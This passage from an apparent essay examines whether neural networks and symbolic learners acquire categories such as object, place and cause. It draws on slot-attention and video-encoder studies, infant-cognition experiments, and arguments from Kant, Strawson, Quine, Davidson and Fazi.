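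Letcher and colleagues report that the method also works when these conditions don't hold. They extracted a model from a Reacher agent trained on only four goals, all about position, and the model was good enough to plan nearly optimally for reaching particular velocities. This supports Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's suggestion that a controller can contain information about change that its explicit simulator lacks. But when the goals don't fully determine the model, the result can depend on where the extraction started, so some of the accuracy may come from the method rather than the agent.

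A model of transitions predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, but does not necessarily identify what causes what within a scene. It may correctly predict that a brick in Breakout disappears when the ball arrives, without representing that the ball removed it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an earlier paper by Richens and Tom Everitt, comes closer to showing that agents represent such causes. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it continues to perform well under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment.

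These proofs start from a description that already divides up the world. Letcher and colleagues take the list of states and the rewards as given, and the causal theorem is about how a given set of variables affect one another. Such a theorem can show that a capable agent must capture the effect of a switch on a lamp if both are among the variables, but not whether an agent that received only pixels would divide the scene into a switch and a lamp.

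## Do the categories come from the data, the training objective or the architecture?

If a network that receives only pixels divides a scene into a switch and a lamp, the division could come from regularities in the training data, from a training objective that rewarded it, or from the architecture, which is the arrangement of steps and connections that the designers fix before training. Psychologists have a similar dispute about infants.

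### Innate or learned?

Spelke holds that the core systems are innate, and part of the evidence is how early they appear. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box, so they apparently still represented the box. Jean Piaget had concluded from watching infants search for hidden toys that object permanence begins at around eight months.

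By five months, an infant who is awake for nine hours a day has had more than 1,000 hours of visual experience, which is plenty of time to learn. When Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a rod moving behind a block, the newborns reacted as if they had seen two short pieces. Four-month-olds perceive one rod, so infants may learn this in between, although the ability could also mature without learning, as teeth do.

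Experiments on chicks, in which researchers can control everything the animal sees, support the other side. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a partly hidden triangle, and the chicks later preferred a whole triangle to one with the hidden part missing. So a chick's brain can complete partly hidden shapes with very little visual experience, but this doesn't show that a human brain does.

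Training a network cannot show how infants come to have a category. If a network with no built-in category of object learned one from what an infant sees, this would weaken one argument for innateness, that experience contains too little information to learn the category. Infants might still be born with it. If the network failed, we would know only that this architecture and objective were not enough. Garrido and colleagues report that V-JEPA performs above chance even after training on about a week of video, and they argue that this challenges the idea that core knowledge has to be hardwired. However, V-JEPA has some built-in structure before training.

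### What does a network have before training?

When researchers say that a network learned "from scratch", they usually mean that its parameters started at random values. Its designers still decided how it divides its input and what other information it receives.

| Network | What the designers supply | Related category |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | words or fragments of words, in order | time |
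| Image encoder | a grid of patches, with the position of each | place |
| Video encoder | the same grid, with the frames in order | place and time |
| FloWM | a map of the floor whose contents shift at fixed speeds | place and object |
| ToMnet | an input that marks which thing is the agent | agent |

Language models and image encoders are given only the position of each word or patch, which is much less than a category. A patch's position is its place in the picture, so a cup that stays still can appear in a different patch when the camera turns. Word order can also differ from the order of events, as in "she ate after she had washed", which mentions the meal first. The network still has to learn how these positions relate to the world. FloWM and ToMnet start with much more, because their designers built in part of what the category requires.

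Training data can also contain categories that people put there. Writers already distinguish things, agents and events, and their grammar reflects some of these distinctions. A language model that treats "nurse" differently from "oar" has learned to do so from people who already made the distinction. Photographs also reflect human categories, though more weakly, because people tend to point their cameras at whole objects.

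### Slots that compete for an image

Some designers build in a format for objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a component that divides an image among a few "slots", lists of numbers that can each describe one object. An encoder first computes a list of features xᵢ for each location in the image, including information about the location itself. The slots sⱼ start as random lists, all drawn from the same distribution. Slot Attention then repeats four steps, three times in the original experiments:

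1. It compares every location with every slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ) / √D
2. It divides each location among the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)
3. It averages the features for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ
4. It uses a small network to update each slot from its old value and uⱼ.

The functions k, q and v are learned weighted sums, and D is the length of the lists they produce. All slots share the same parameters.

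The slots compete in the second step, because their shares of each location add up to 1 and one slot can gain a larger share only if others lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 over the locations instead, so two slots could both concentrate on the same locations.

Suppose two slots compete for an image with two red patches and one blue patch. After the first comparison, slot A has shares of 0.9 and 0.8 in the red patches and 0.1 in the blue one. Slot B has the remaining 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Red patches then make up 1.7/1.8 = 94% of A's average, and the blue patch makes up 0.9/1.2 = 75% of B's. The update usually moves A closer to red and B closer to blue, so the next comparison divides the patches less evenly between the slots.

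Locatello and colleagues trained the slots without labels. A decoder turned each slot into a picture and a mask that determined where that picture counted, and they trained the whole network so that the combined pictures reproduced the original image. The designers supply the number of slots, the competition between them and a common format. Together these provide the repeated structure that a category of object needs, but the network has to learn which features belong together.

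Locatello and colleagues also replaced Slot Attention with a plain network that produced slots in a fixed order, but kept the same images and objective. They scored how well the resulting groups matched the true objects, with 100 being perfect and about 0 being chance. On CLEVR6, a collection of simulated scenes with a few simple objects, the score was 98.8 with Slot Attention and 60.4 without it. On a collection of flat coloured shapes, the scores were 91.3 and 60.3. This is good evidence that architecture matters for such images. But the plain network lacked both the competition and the common format, so we can't tell which one raised the scores.

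### Are slots necessary?

*Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning* (2024) reports that slots trained to reconstruct pixels have some success on synthetic images, but need features from a well-trained encoder to work on real ones. One such system, Dinosaur, trains its slots to reconstruct the activations of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, instead of pixels. Some of the grouping its slots perform may therefore already be present in DINO, which has no slots.

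The designers' choices also affect what counts as an object. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes two common errors: splitting one object among several slots and merging several objects into one slot. The right division can depend on the task, since a tree may be one object for one task and a collection of branches and leaves for another.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that other methods have largely achieved what slots were meant to. They compared three slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, which outline each thing in an image without naming it. The test images show scanned 3D objects on realistic backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects per image in the simpler set and 11 to 23 in the crowded one. In the table, "grouping" measures how well a model separates the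 objects from one another, and "outlines" measures how closely its regions fit the objects.

| Model | Grouping, simpler | Outlines, simpler | Grouping, crowded | Outlines, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Dinosaur, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

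The segmentation models scored better than the slot models on every measure, even though HQES was trained on only 151,000 images. But those images came with outlines of the objects in them, while the slot models were trained without outlines. The comparison shows that outlines are a better way to teach a network where objects are, which is useful for engineering, but it doesn't show that a network discovers objects equally well without slots. A fairer test of that would compare slots with a plain encoder such as DINOv2, since probes can recover much of the information about which patches belong together from its features.

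Rubinstein and colleagues then cut out each object, encoded it separately and classified the image by its main object alone. On synthetic images with misleading backgrounds, this gave 78.5% accuracy with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from the fine-tuned Dinosaur. Separating objects can therefore help a network ignore irrelevant surroundings. Finding the main object remains difficult, and one of the study's two methods for selecting it uses the correct label. The researchers also found little evidence that object-centred networks learn from fewer examples or help to identify causes, two other benefits that people often claim for them.

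For learned simulators, the most direct comparison is FloWM against McMillen and Yilmaz's tracker. It shows that keeping one record per object helps, but not that a network would learn to do so.

### A program that searches for a theory

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the Apperception Engine, which has much more built in than a format for objects. This program, which is not a neural network, takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory of what produces them, written in a logical language. The theory lists objects with their properties and relations, the initial facts, rules for what happens next, and constraints, such as that a lamp is either on or off. Facts persist until an incompatible fact replaces them. When the program runs the theory forwards, the result must match every reading.

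The theory also has to satisfy four conditions of unity:

- **Spatial unity:** a chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property and relation appears in some constraint, as "on" and "off" do when each excludes the other.
- **Static unity:** the facts that hold at the same time satisfy all the constraints together.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules connect each state to the next.

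Any relation between two objects counts as "spatial". Among the theories that meet the conditions, the engine favors the shortest, measured by the number of starting facts plus the number of conditions and conclusions in the rules.

One of the paper's examples has two sensors, a and b, and ten time steps, with some readings missing. The engine may add a third object, c, that no sensor detects, and arrange the three in a ring, with b to the right of a, c to the right of b, and a to the right of c. Two rules are then enough: if an object is on, its right-hand neighbour will be on at the next step, and if it is off, its neighbour will be off.

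| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, reading | – | off | on | on | – | on | on | off | on | – |
| b, reading | – | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | – | – |
| a, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| b, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| c, theory | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

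The theory matches all the readings and fills in the missing ones. It has six starting facts (three states and three neighbour relations) and two rules with three parts each, so its total size is 6 + 6 = 12.

However, other theories also reproduce the same readings and satisfy the four conditions. One, with a cost of 16, replaces the third object with three hidden states that each sensor passes through in turn. In another, with a cost of 17, the sensors move across cells that are permanently black or white. The three theories differ in which objects exist and what moves. The choice between them depends on the measure of cost, which comes from the designers.

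The conditions also permit theories that explain nothing. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a unified theory by constructing one that gives each sensor a separate state for every time step. That theory is in effect a copy of the data, much like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe.

### What do the unity conditions contribute?

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on rows of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, on rhythms and nursery tunes, and on letter puzzles such as "a, b, b, c, c, …". A prediction counted as correct only if every sensor value was right. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the engine.

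| Version | Cells (256 tasks) | Music (30) | Letters (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without minimising cost | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

The paper's introduction describes ablations of all four conditions, but the results cover only conceptual and spatial unity. Temporal unity can't be removed in the same way, because the language's definition of a history already guarantees it. The paper gives no figures for static unity.

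The engine fails almost completely without conceptual unity, but largely because of how its language works. If "on" and "off" don't exclude each other, a cell that switches off also stays on, and facts accumulate until they carry no information. A neural network that overwrites its activations at every step doesn't have this problem. Spatial unity affected the result on only four of 256 tasks for the cells, one of 30 for the letters and none for the music, where the information supplied to the engine already guaranteed spatial unity. These results are therefore weak evidence that other learners need either condition.

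The engine also got 90% of 20 tasks right in which moving objects passed behind one another. For these tasks, however, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave it the list of moving objects, the cells of the grid and the relations "right" and "below" (*Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, 2020). The engine had to work out how the objects moved, but it didn't have to discover that there were objects.

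Evans and colleagues' system did much better than two kinds of neural network, each of which could train only on the single short sequence it had to predict. The researchers acknowledge that this lack of data explains the networks' weak results. They also chose not to use an architecture that applies the same weights at every location, because it would have built in the assumption that neighbouring cells matter. The comparison shows that strong built-in assumptions help when data is scarce, but not whether a network with plenty of data would need them.

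Every sequence contains less than 300 bits, while a black-and-white image of 18 by 18 pixels has 324 bits. The program also receives its readings as ready-made symbols such as "sensor a is on". The experiments show that a program with these conditions built in can find useful theories of tiny worlds, but they don't test whether it could find objects in a video.

### Learning from a child's point of view

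*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tests whether a general video encoder learns better from the kind of video a child sees. The researchers trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. They then used the IntPhys 2 benchmark to compare this model with models trained on other videos and with a VideoMAE trained on SAYCam.

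| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | children's head cameras, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | mixed collection, over 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

SAYCam is about 0.03% as long as the largest collection (the paper gives 0.01%, which doesn't match its own figures). The researchers conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggest that children may also learn by relating their own movements to what they see.

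We can't learn much about the causes of failure from the scores. The test has 506 pairs of videos, so a model that guessed would often score two percentage points above or below 50%. All the models score close to that, so we can't use the test to determine which kind of training is better. V-JEPA's success on the original IntPhys shows that training on video alone can be enough for a model to handle brief disappearances in simple scenes, although that version of V-JEPA was trained on much more video.

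SAYCam also differs from what young infants learn from. The children were between 6 and 32 months old, while the infants in the drawbridge experiment were five months old. The researchers point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. A better study would use recordings from the first months of life, with measurements of the infant's movements, and compare models on a task that at least one of them can pass.

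### Changing one thing at a time

To find out where a category comes from, researchers would ideally change only one of three things at a time: the data, the objective or the architecture. Replacing Slot Attention with a plain network came close to doing this for architecture. Comparing two versions of Othello-GPT did something similar for data, and only the version trained on random games treated identical boards alike. But that version was also trained on far more games, so their variety alone may not explain the difference.

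Comparisons of objectives are harder to interpret. DINOv2 had a much stronger binding signal than the masked autoencoder, but the two had also trained on different images, and the masked autoencoder did best when researchers looked inside its attention heads. Similarly, among video encoders, V-JEPA's surprise scores were far better than a pixel predictor's, but larger probes could tell possible from impossible events almost as well using VideoMAE's representations as V-JEPA's. In both cases, the objective may have more effect on where a network keeps information and how easily a simple function can read it than on whether the information is there. An objective can also determine the form of a representation, as with the grid-like patterns that appeared only for some training targets.

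The effects of the data, the objective and the architecture also depend on each other. Slot models trained to reconstruct pixels can find simple shapes, but they do poorly on photographs unless they are trained to reconstruct DINO's activations instead. The benefit of slots therefore varies with the data and the objective, so there may be no fixed share of the category "object" that comes from each of the three. One could measure these interactions by training eight networks, one for each combination of architecture (with or without slots), data (simple scenes or real videos) and objective (predicting pixels or activations). Each network would need testing on kinds of object missing from its training data.

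## Must anything that represents a world use these categories?

Training networks in different ways could show how a particular network came to have a category such as object, but not whether some other network might represent a world without it. Immanuel Kant argued that human beings cannot do without certain categories, and we need to understand his argument before asking whether it applies to anything else.

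### Space and time as forms of sensing

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant distinguishes two abilities. Sensibility lets us take things in when they affect us, and the understanding lets us think about what we have taken in. Each has forms that it does not get from experience. The forms of sensibility are space and time, and those of the understanding are twelve categories, including substance and cause.

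His argument about space has three main steps:

1. To sense things as outside me, and as next to one another in different places, I must already represent space. I can't have had such experiences first and then derived the idea of space from them.
2. I can think of space with nothing in it, but I can't imagine that there is no space.
3. There is only one space, and particular spaces are parts of it. Particular dogs, by contrast, are examples of the concept "dog" and not parts of one big dog. Space is therefore not a general concept, so it belongs to sensing and not to thinking.

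Kant argues similarly about time. Nobody could perceive two things as simultaneous or successive without already representing time. Change also depends on time, because a thing can be in a place and not be there only at different times.

Kant concludes that space and time are conditions of human sensing and do not belong to things considered apart from our senses, which goes further than his three steps. Even if I need to represent space to sense two cups side by side, the cups might really be side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* reports a comparison with breathing, in which we can work out from our lungs what the air must be like, but our lungs don't make the air that way.

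The first step has a small-scale parallel in vision transformers. Their designers have to supply the position of each image patch, because the network needs some ordering of its input before it can represent one thing as left of another. But these encoders have trouble with changes of viewpoint, which shows that a grid of patches is much less than a representation of space.

### Substance and cause as forms of judging

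For Kant, thinking consists of making judgments, which bring different representations together under a concept. He lists twelve basic forms of judgment and derives one category from each. Three of them concern relations:

| Form of judgment | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A is B | The stone is warm | A substance and its properties |
| If A, then B | If the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm | Cause and effect |
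| Either A or B | The stone is in the sun or in the shade | Things that act on one another |

The third derivation is much less obvious than the other two. The remaining nine categories concern quantity (such as unity and plurality), quality (such as reality and negation) and modality (such as possibility and necessity). Agent is not on the list, and Kant assigns place and time to sensibility, so the Kantian categories differ from those Spelke attributes to infants.

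Kant wanted to answer David Hume, who held that we never observe a causal power, only one event after another, and that the idea of such a power therefore has no legitimate use. Kant agreed that no observation could justify the idea. He looked instead for something about our experience that Hume would accept, and tried to show that it would be impossible unless the categories applied. Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. Simplified from the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* (2009), it runs as follows:

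1. I can think of my different perceptions as belonging to one and the same subject, me.
2. I do not perceive this subject, and no single perception shows that its subject is also the subject of another.
3. I can therefore represent this sameness only through the way my perceptions fit together.
4. For them to fit together in the right way, I have to combine them. Kant calls this synthesis.
5. I combine them by the same rules that I use to form judgments, and these rules are the categories.
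6. The categories therefore apply to whatever I can experience as mine.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Someone could accept that experience needs rules of combination and still doubt that it needs these twelve. Hume would also say that association connects perceptions without any such rules, so Kant has to show that association produces the wrong kind of unity.

Kant's best-known example concerns cause. When I look over a house, I can see the roof and the door in either order. When I watch a ship drift downstream, I can't see it lower down first. In both cases I have one perception after another, and Kant argues that I can take the ship's movement as an event only if a causal rule fixes the order. P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher who defended much of Kant's position, rejected this step. If the ship moved downstream, my perceptions had to come in that order, but it does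 not follow that anything forced the ship to move. Video presents a similar contrast between a camera panning along parked cars and a car driving past. An encoder could distinguish them by whether the background also moves, without representing a cause.

### Could other thinkers have other categories?

Kant limits his claim about space and time to people. Of other beings' ways of sensing, he writes that "we cannot judge" whether the same conditions bind them. He is less clear about the categories. Gomes, Moore and Stephenson (2022), in *On the Necessity of the Categories*, ask what he thought about other thinkers who, like us, receive things through senses and think about them with concepts. They distinguish three positions:

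| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| Necessity | We can know that such thinkers could not have other categories |
| Contingency | We can know that they could |
| Undecidability | We cannot know whether they could |

Early on, Gomes and colleagues set aside the view that the categories are contingent. They argue that if we can't know whether other forms of sensing are possible, it would be strange if we could know that other forms of thinking are.

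Kant's texts don't settle which of the other two is right. In one passage he says that we can give no further reason why we have precisely these categories, or why we have space and time. This seems to leave room for thinkers with different categories, but he may mean that we can give no further reason why all thinkers of this kind have these. Elsewhere he says that the categories extend to objects of any kind of sensing, whether or not it resembles ours. That means we could think about all such objects with our categories, but not that every thinker must, since another might think about the same objects with different ones.

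Each position also leaves something unexplained. A defender of necessity has to explain how we could know that every possible thinker needs the categories. If we know this by analysing the idea of a thinker, the analysis has to yield all twelve categories. If the knowledge has another source, Kant's usual explanation doesn't help, because it relies on space and time, which may be peculiar to us. A defender of undecidability has to explain why we can know that every such thinker combines representations into a unity, but not whether it uses our categories to do so. One explanation, based on a proposal by Béatrice Longuenesse, is that the categories depend partly on the forms of sensing. But this would leave the forms of judgment unexplained, and Kant ties these closely to the categories.

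Gomes and colleagues consider whether Kant thought we cannot even know which of the two positions is right. They conclude that he could have stayed neutral between them but, given his other views about self-knowledge, could not have asserted as a doctrine that we cannot know.

Two of the three philosophers later looked for an answer in Kant's ethics. In *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories*, Gomes and Stephenson (2026) use premises they find in his work. They argue that every thinker of the relevant kind is subject to the moral law, and that whoever is subject to it is free. A free thinker must have the concept of freedom, which requires the concept of causation because Kant understands freedom as a kind of causality. Whoever has one category has them all, so every such thinker has our categories. This conclusion rests on practical grounds, because we accept that we are free on the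 basis of our awareness of moral demands, not evidence of freedom.

One could object that our awareness of the moral law shows only that human beings are subject to it, or that other free beings might represent their freedom without our concept of cause. Gomes and Stephenson find difficulties in both objections and think the case for practical necessity is strong unless someone successfully defends one of them. They also argue that, for Kant, practical and theoretical reason can't contradict each other, so the argument would rule out contingency altogether. The argument would not show that theoretical reason leaves the question open, because theoretical reason might support the same conclusion.

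Kant's arguments do not establish what a video encoder must contain, because they concern beings that can think of their perceptions as their own, make judgments and, in the practical argument, recognise moral demands. Recovering a ball's direction from V-JEPA 2 with a probe does not show that the model can do any of these things. Even if Kant held the necessity view and was right, a network could predict videos well without the category of cause, because it might not be a thinker in his sense.

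### Things we can come back to

Strawson tried to keep the core of Kant's argument without the claim that space and time belong only to our way of sensing. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), he starts from a self-conscious being that can think of its experiences as its own. This requires it to think of them as experiences, and so to distinguish how things are from how it experiences them. Strawson argues that it can make this distinction only if it experiences objects that exist independently of it.

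In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson asks what it takes to think of the world as one system of things in space and time. Suppose I leave a cup on the table, go out and come back. If I could never count the cup I find as the one I left, I would have no reason to treat the room as the same place. Each period of observation would have its own space. To have a single system, I must identify some things as the same after a gap, which means treating them as having existed while I wasn't observing them. This is close to object permanence. If the argument is right, the categories of object and place depend on each other.

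Strawson also asks whether this requires space itself. He imagines a being that can only hear. A steady background tone changes gradually in pitch, and other sounds get louder or fainter as it changes. If a melody fades as the tone rises and returns when the tone comes back down, the being could treat the melody as having continued elsewhere in the meantime, with the tone's pitch serving as position. On this view, a model of sounds might satisfy the requirement with a substitute for space, so a probe's failure to find ordinary coordinates would not show that the model fails the requirement.

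Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that arguments of this kind prove too little. Strawson wanted to show a sceptic that objects continue to exist when no one perceives them. Stroud replied that the argument may show only that we must believe they do, or that it must look to us as if they do. To get from what we must believe to what is true, we would need a further assumption, for example that the world cannot differ from how we must think of it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such an assumption would refute the sceptic without the rest of the argument.

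This objection matters much less here than in the debate about scepticism. We already accept that lasting objects exist and want to know whether a network has to represent them, so a conclusion about how a thinker must represent things would be enough.

Stefan Körner raised a more serious problem for our purposes. To show that a set of categories is the only possible one, we would have to rule out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Strawson can show that some alternatives fail, such as a world of sounds with nothing like position, but he can't check them all.

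Whether the categories are necessary also depends on what counts as representing a world. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the network trained on Amazon reviews has a world model that contains only the writer's sentiment, so a world model doesn't need objects, places or causes. If representing a world instead means distinguishing how things are from how they appear, and finding the same things again after a gap, then it requires objects and something like places, though this follows mostly from the definition. It is still an open question whether a system could distinguish how things are from how they appear without being able to find the same things again, but Strawson's argument is a serious reason to think it could not.

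### What does a zebra code refer to?

Kant and Strawson argue that certain categories are indispensable. W. V. Quine worried instead that we may be unable to tell which categories someone is using. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". If the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match, each translation of "gavagai" fits everything the speakers say and do.

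Researchers can look inside a network, whereas Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour. To see whether this helps, we can suppose that probes perfectly read a network's representation of the image with two identical zebras.

| What the probe reports | In terms of zebras | In terms of zebra parts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 is positive | It shows a zebra | It shows an undetached part of a zebra |
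| Patches 1 and 2 match | They show the same zebra | They show parts of one zebra |
| The count is two | There are two zebras | There are parts from two zebras |

The two readings are true of exactly the same images, so labelling the training images by either one produces the same labels and the same probe weights. No control task or held-out group can distinguish between the readings.

Interventions don't help us choose between the two interpretations either. They can show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, but if we edit the activations so that patch 1 goes with the second zebra, both interpretations predict the same change in the output. The causes of the activations don't distinguish the interpretations, because a zebra never comes into view without its parts.

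In other cases, the choice of probe does settle the matter, but only if we assume that a readout should be simple. We prefer to describe Othello-GPT's discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white" because a linear probe can then read them. This is a good reason, but it depends on a rule that the researcher supplies. Access to the activations has therefore moved part of the indeterminacy into that rule. The rule doesn't distinguish zebras from zebra parts, because the same probe reads both.

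Examining a network's internals can still answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. One network might keep a single record for each zebra, while another keeps linked records for the head and the legs, and both could give the same answers about every picture. We could tell them apart by editing the colour in one record and checking whether the whole animal changes or only its legs. Quine would count our uncertainty here as ordinary ignorance, which more evidence can remove. He thought the deeper indeterminacy about reference affects our own words too, so it is no special reason to deny that networks represent objects. It also doesn't affect whether a network predicts that a ball will move as a whole and a pile of sand will scatter. If having a category means making such predictions, we can test for it without settling what the network's internal code refers to.

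### Could a network's categories be wholly alien?

Donald Davidson used Quine's idea that we understand others by translating them to argue against the view that others might see the world through a wholly different set of concepts. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he argues that nothing could show that a creature had such a scheme. If we could translate what it says, its concepts would not be wholly different from ours, and if we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it was speaking at all. We also can't compare schemes from a position outside all of them.

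Partial differences are possible on his view, but we can identify them only against a background of agreement. Suppose someone calls a passing yawl a "ketch", a similar kind of sailing boat. They may have misjudged the position of a mast, or they may use the word differently from us. To decide, we have to assume that most of their other beliefs are true and see which explanation fits better.

As in translation, a researcher can recognise a category in a network only by matching activations to a description that people understand. If a network organised its input by categories we have no words for, our probes would fail, and we could not tell it apart from a network with no categories.

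Davidson's argument is weaker for a learned simulator than for a speaker. He needs the step from "we can translate nothing" to "we have no reason to think there is a language". With a simulator, we can have another reason to think that it represents something, because we can check its predictions against the next frame without translating anything. If it accurately predicted collisions for objects that were not in its training data, but every probe we could devise failed, we would have good evidence that it captured something about collisions in a form we did not understand. Nobody has shown that such a network exists, and failure with today's probes would not prove that its categories were beyond us. Still, the idea of a network with categories we cannot understand makes sense, and Davidson denied that the equivalent idea made sense for languages.

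In a 2024 essay, M. Beatrice Fazi argued that language models carry out a kind of synthesis, in roughly Kant's sense of uniting separate elements, and that their output is therefore more than an imitation of human language. Shane Denson, commenting on the essay, worried that if each model makes a world of its own, we end up with the relativism that Davidson attacked.

In her reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) argues that a language model builds "a representational world within" and does not refer to "the world". She denies that this makes reality relative. In her view, Davidson misdescribed the philosophers of science he was criticising. Thomas Kuhn, for example, came to hold that only particular groups of terms resist translation between theories, which does not prevent communication. Fazi also rejects Denson's proposal to understand synthesis through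 Jean-Paul Sartre's philosophy. She argues that a structure, not a self, unites a model's representations. She does not claim that models think as people do, and she reserves judgment on whether they understand anything.

Fazi avoids attributing self-consciousness to language models by dropping the self, but she also gives up the premise from which Kant derived the categories, that there is a subject that can call its perceptions its own. Without that premise, we can conclude that a model combines representations, but not that it must combine them as substances and causes. The evidence on how models combine them is mixed. Tags connect each person in a text to the right city, which is a simple kind of synthesis. But CodeLlama seems to gather the contents of a box only when a question requires them, so the "world within" may be much less unified than the phrase suggests.

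### Grading Sora and V-JEPA by Kant

In *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model*, Jianqiu Zhang (2024) uses Kant to judge OpenAI's video generator Sora and Meta's V-JEPA. Zhang argues that a coherent world model needs representations of separate objects, a law of change that governs how they move and alter across space and time, and Kant's categories. He concludes that Sora lacks the law and the categories, and that more training of the same kind would not supply them. He finds that V-JEPA has learned part of the law of change by predicting how patches of video relate across space and time, but has not fully learned the categories and does not use past experience.

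In this work, Zhang infers what happens inside a system from its design, inputs and outputs, without probing or editing activations. This is weak evidence for what a network lacks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against treating the objective that shaped a language model as a complete description of what it does. Later results give Zhang's verdict some support but don't confirm his explanation. V-JEPA succeeded at picking out impossible events in simple scenes but not in realistic ones, and Sora 2 Pro usually failed to continue processes that were hidden from view. A missing category of cause might explain such failures, but so might a short memory or training videos in which hidden things stay still.

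The analysis also assumes that a world model needs Kant's categories. It departs from Kant where this is useful, for example by giving past experience a role in building the world model. It also says that Kant did not claim his list was complete, but Gomes and colleagues cite several passages where he suggests that it is. If the list is open to revision, we need a separate reason to require the items on it.

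Zhang's constructive proposal is easier to test. One encoder receives shuffled video fragments and is trained until its output matches that of a second encoder, which receives the same video in the right order. Success would show that the first encoder could restore the order of events, but not that it used causes to do so, since a network can often order fragments by checking which frames fit together.

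### Do different learners converge?

If these categories were necessary, we would expect different networks to learn them independently. Two hypotheses predict this kind of convergence, although neither is specifically about categories.

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the first in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They claim that as networks get better, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, A and B, they give both the same items, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption. For each item x they find the k items with the most similar activations in each network and measure the overlap:

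alignment = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

Here N_A(x) is the set of x's nearest neighbours in network A. Better language models had higher alignment with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. With ten neighbours out of about a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. But a score of 0.16 also means that, on average, more than eight of an item's ten neighbours differed between the two networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

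They also explain why convergence might happen. For an idealised network that learns which observations occur together, the similarity of two observations' activations approaches

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on the data. Two networks that fit the same co-occurrences will therefore agree on which things are similar, much as the months form a circle both in word vectors and in language models. The explanation assumes that images and text preserve the same information about the world, which holds only roughly, since a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

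Later tests have produced both support and criticism. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text encoder's output into another's without matched pairs of examples. The translated lists of numbers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, which is much stronger agreement than shared neighbours. But the main comparisons were between encoders trained on human text, so their agreement may partly reflect categories already in the writing.

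In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled items, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. So different networks may all place zebras near horses without organising animals in the same way overall.

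John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that most details of a thing have no effect far away from it, and that many kinds of learner will therefore pick out the same few details that do. For example, where a ball lands depends on its overall position and velocity, but almost not at all on the exact positions of its molecules.

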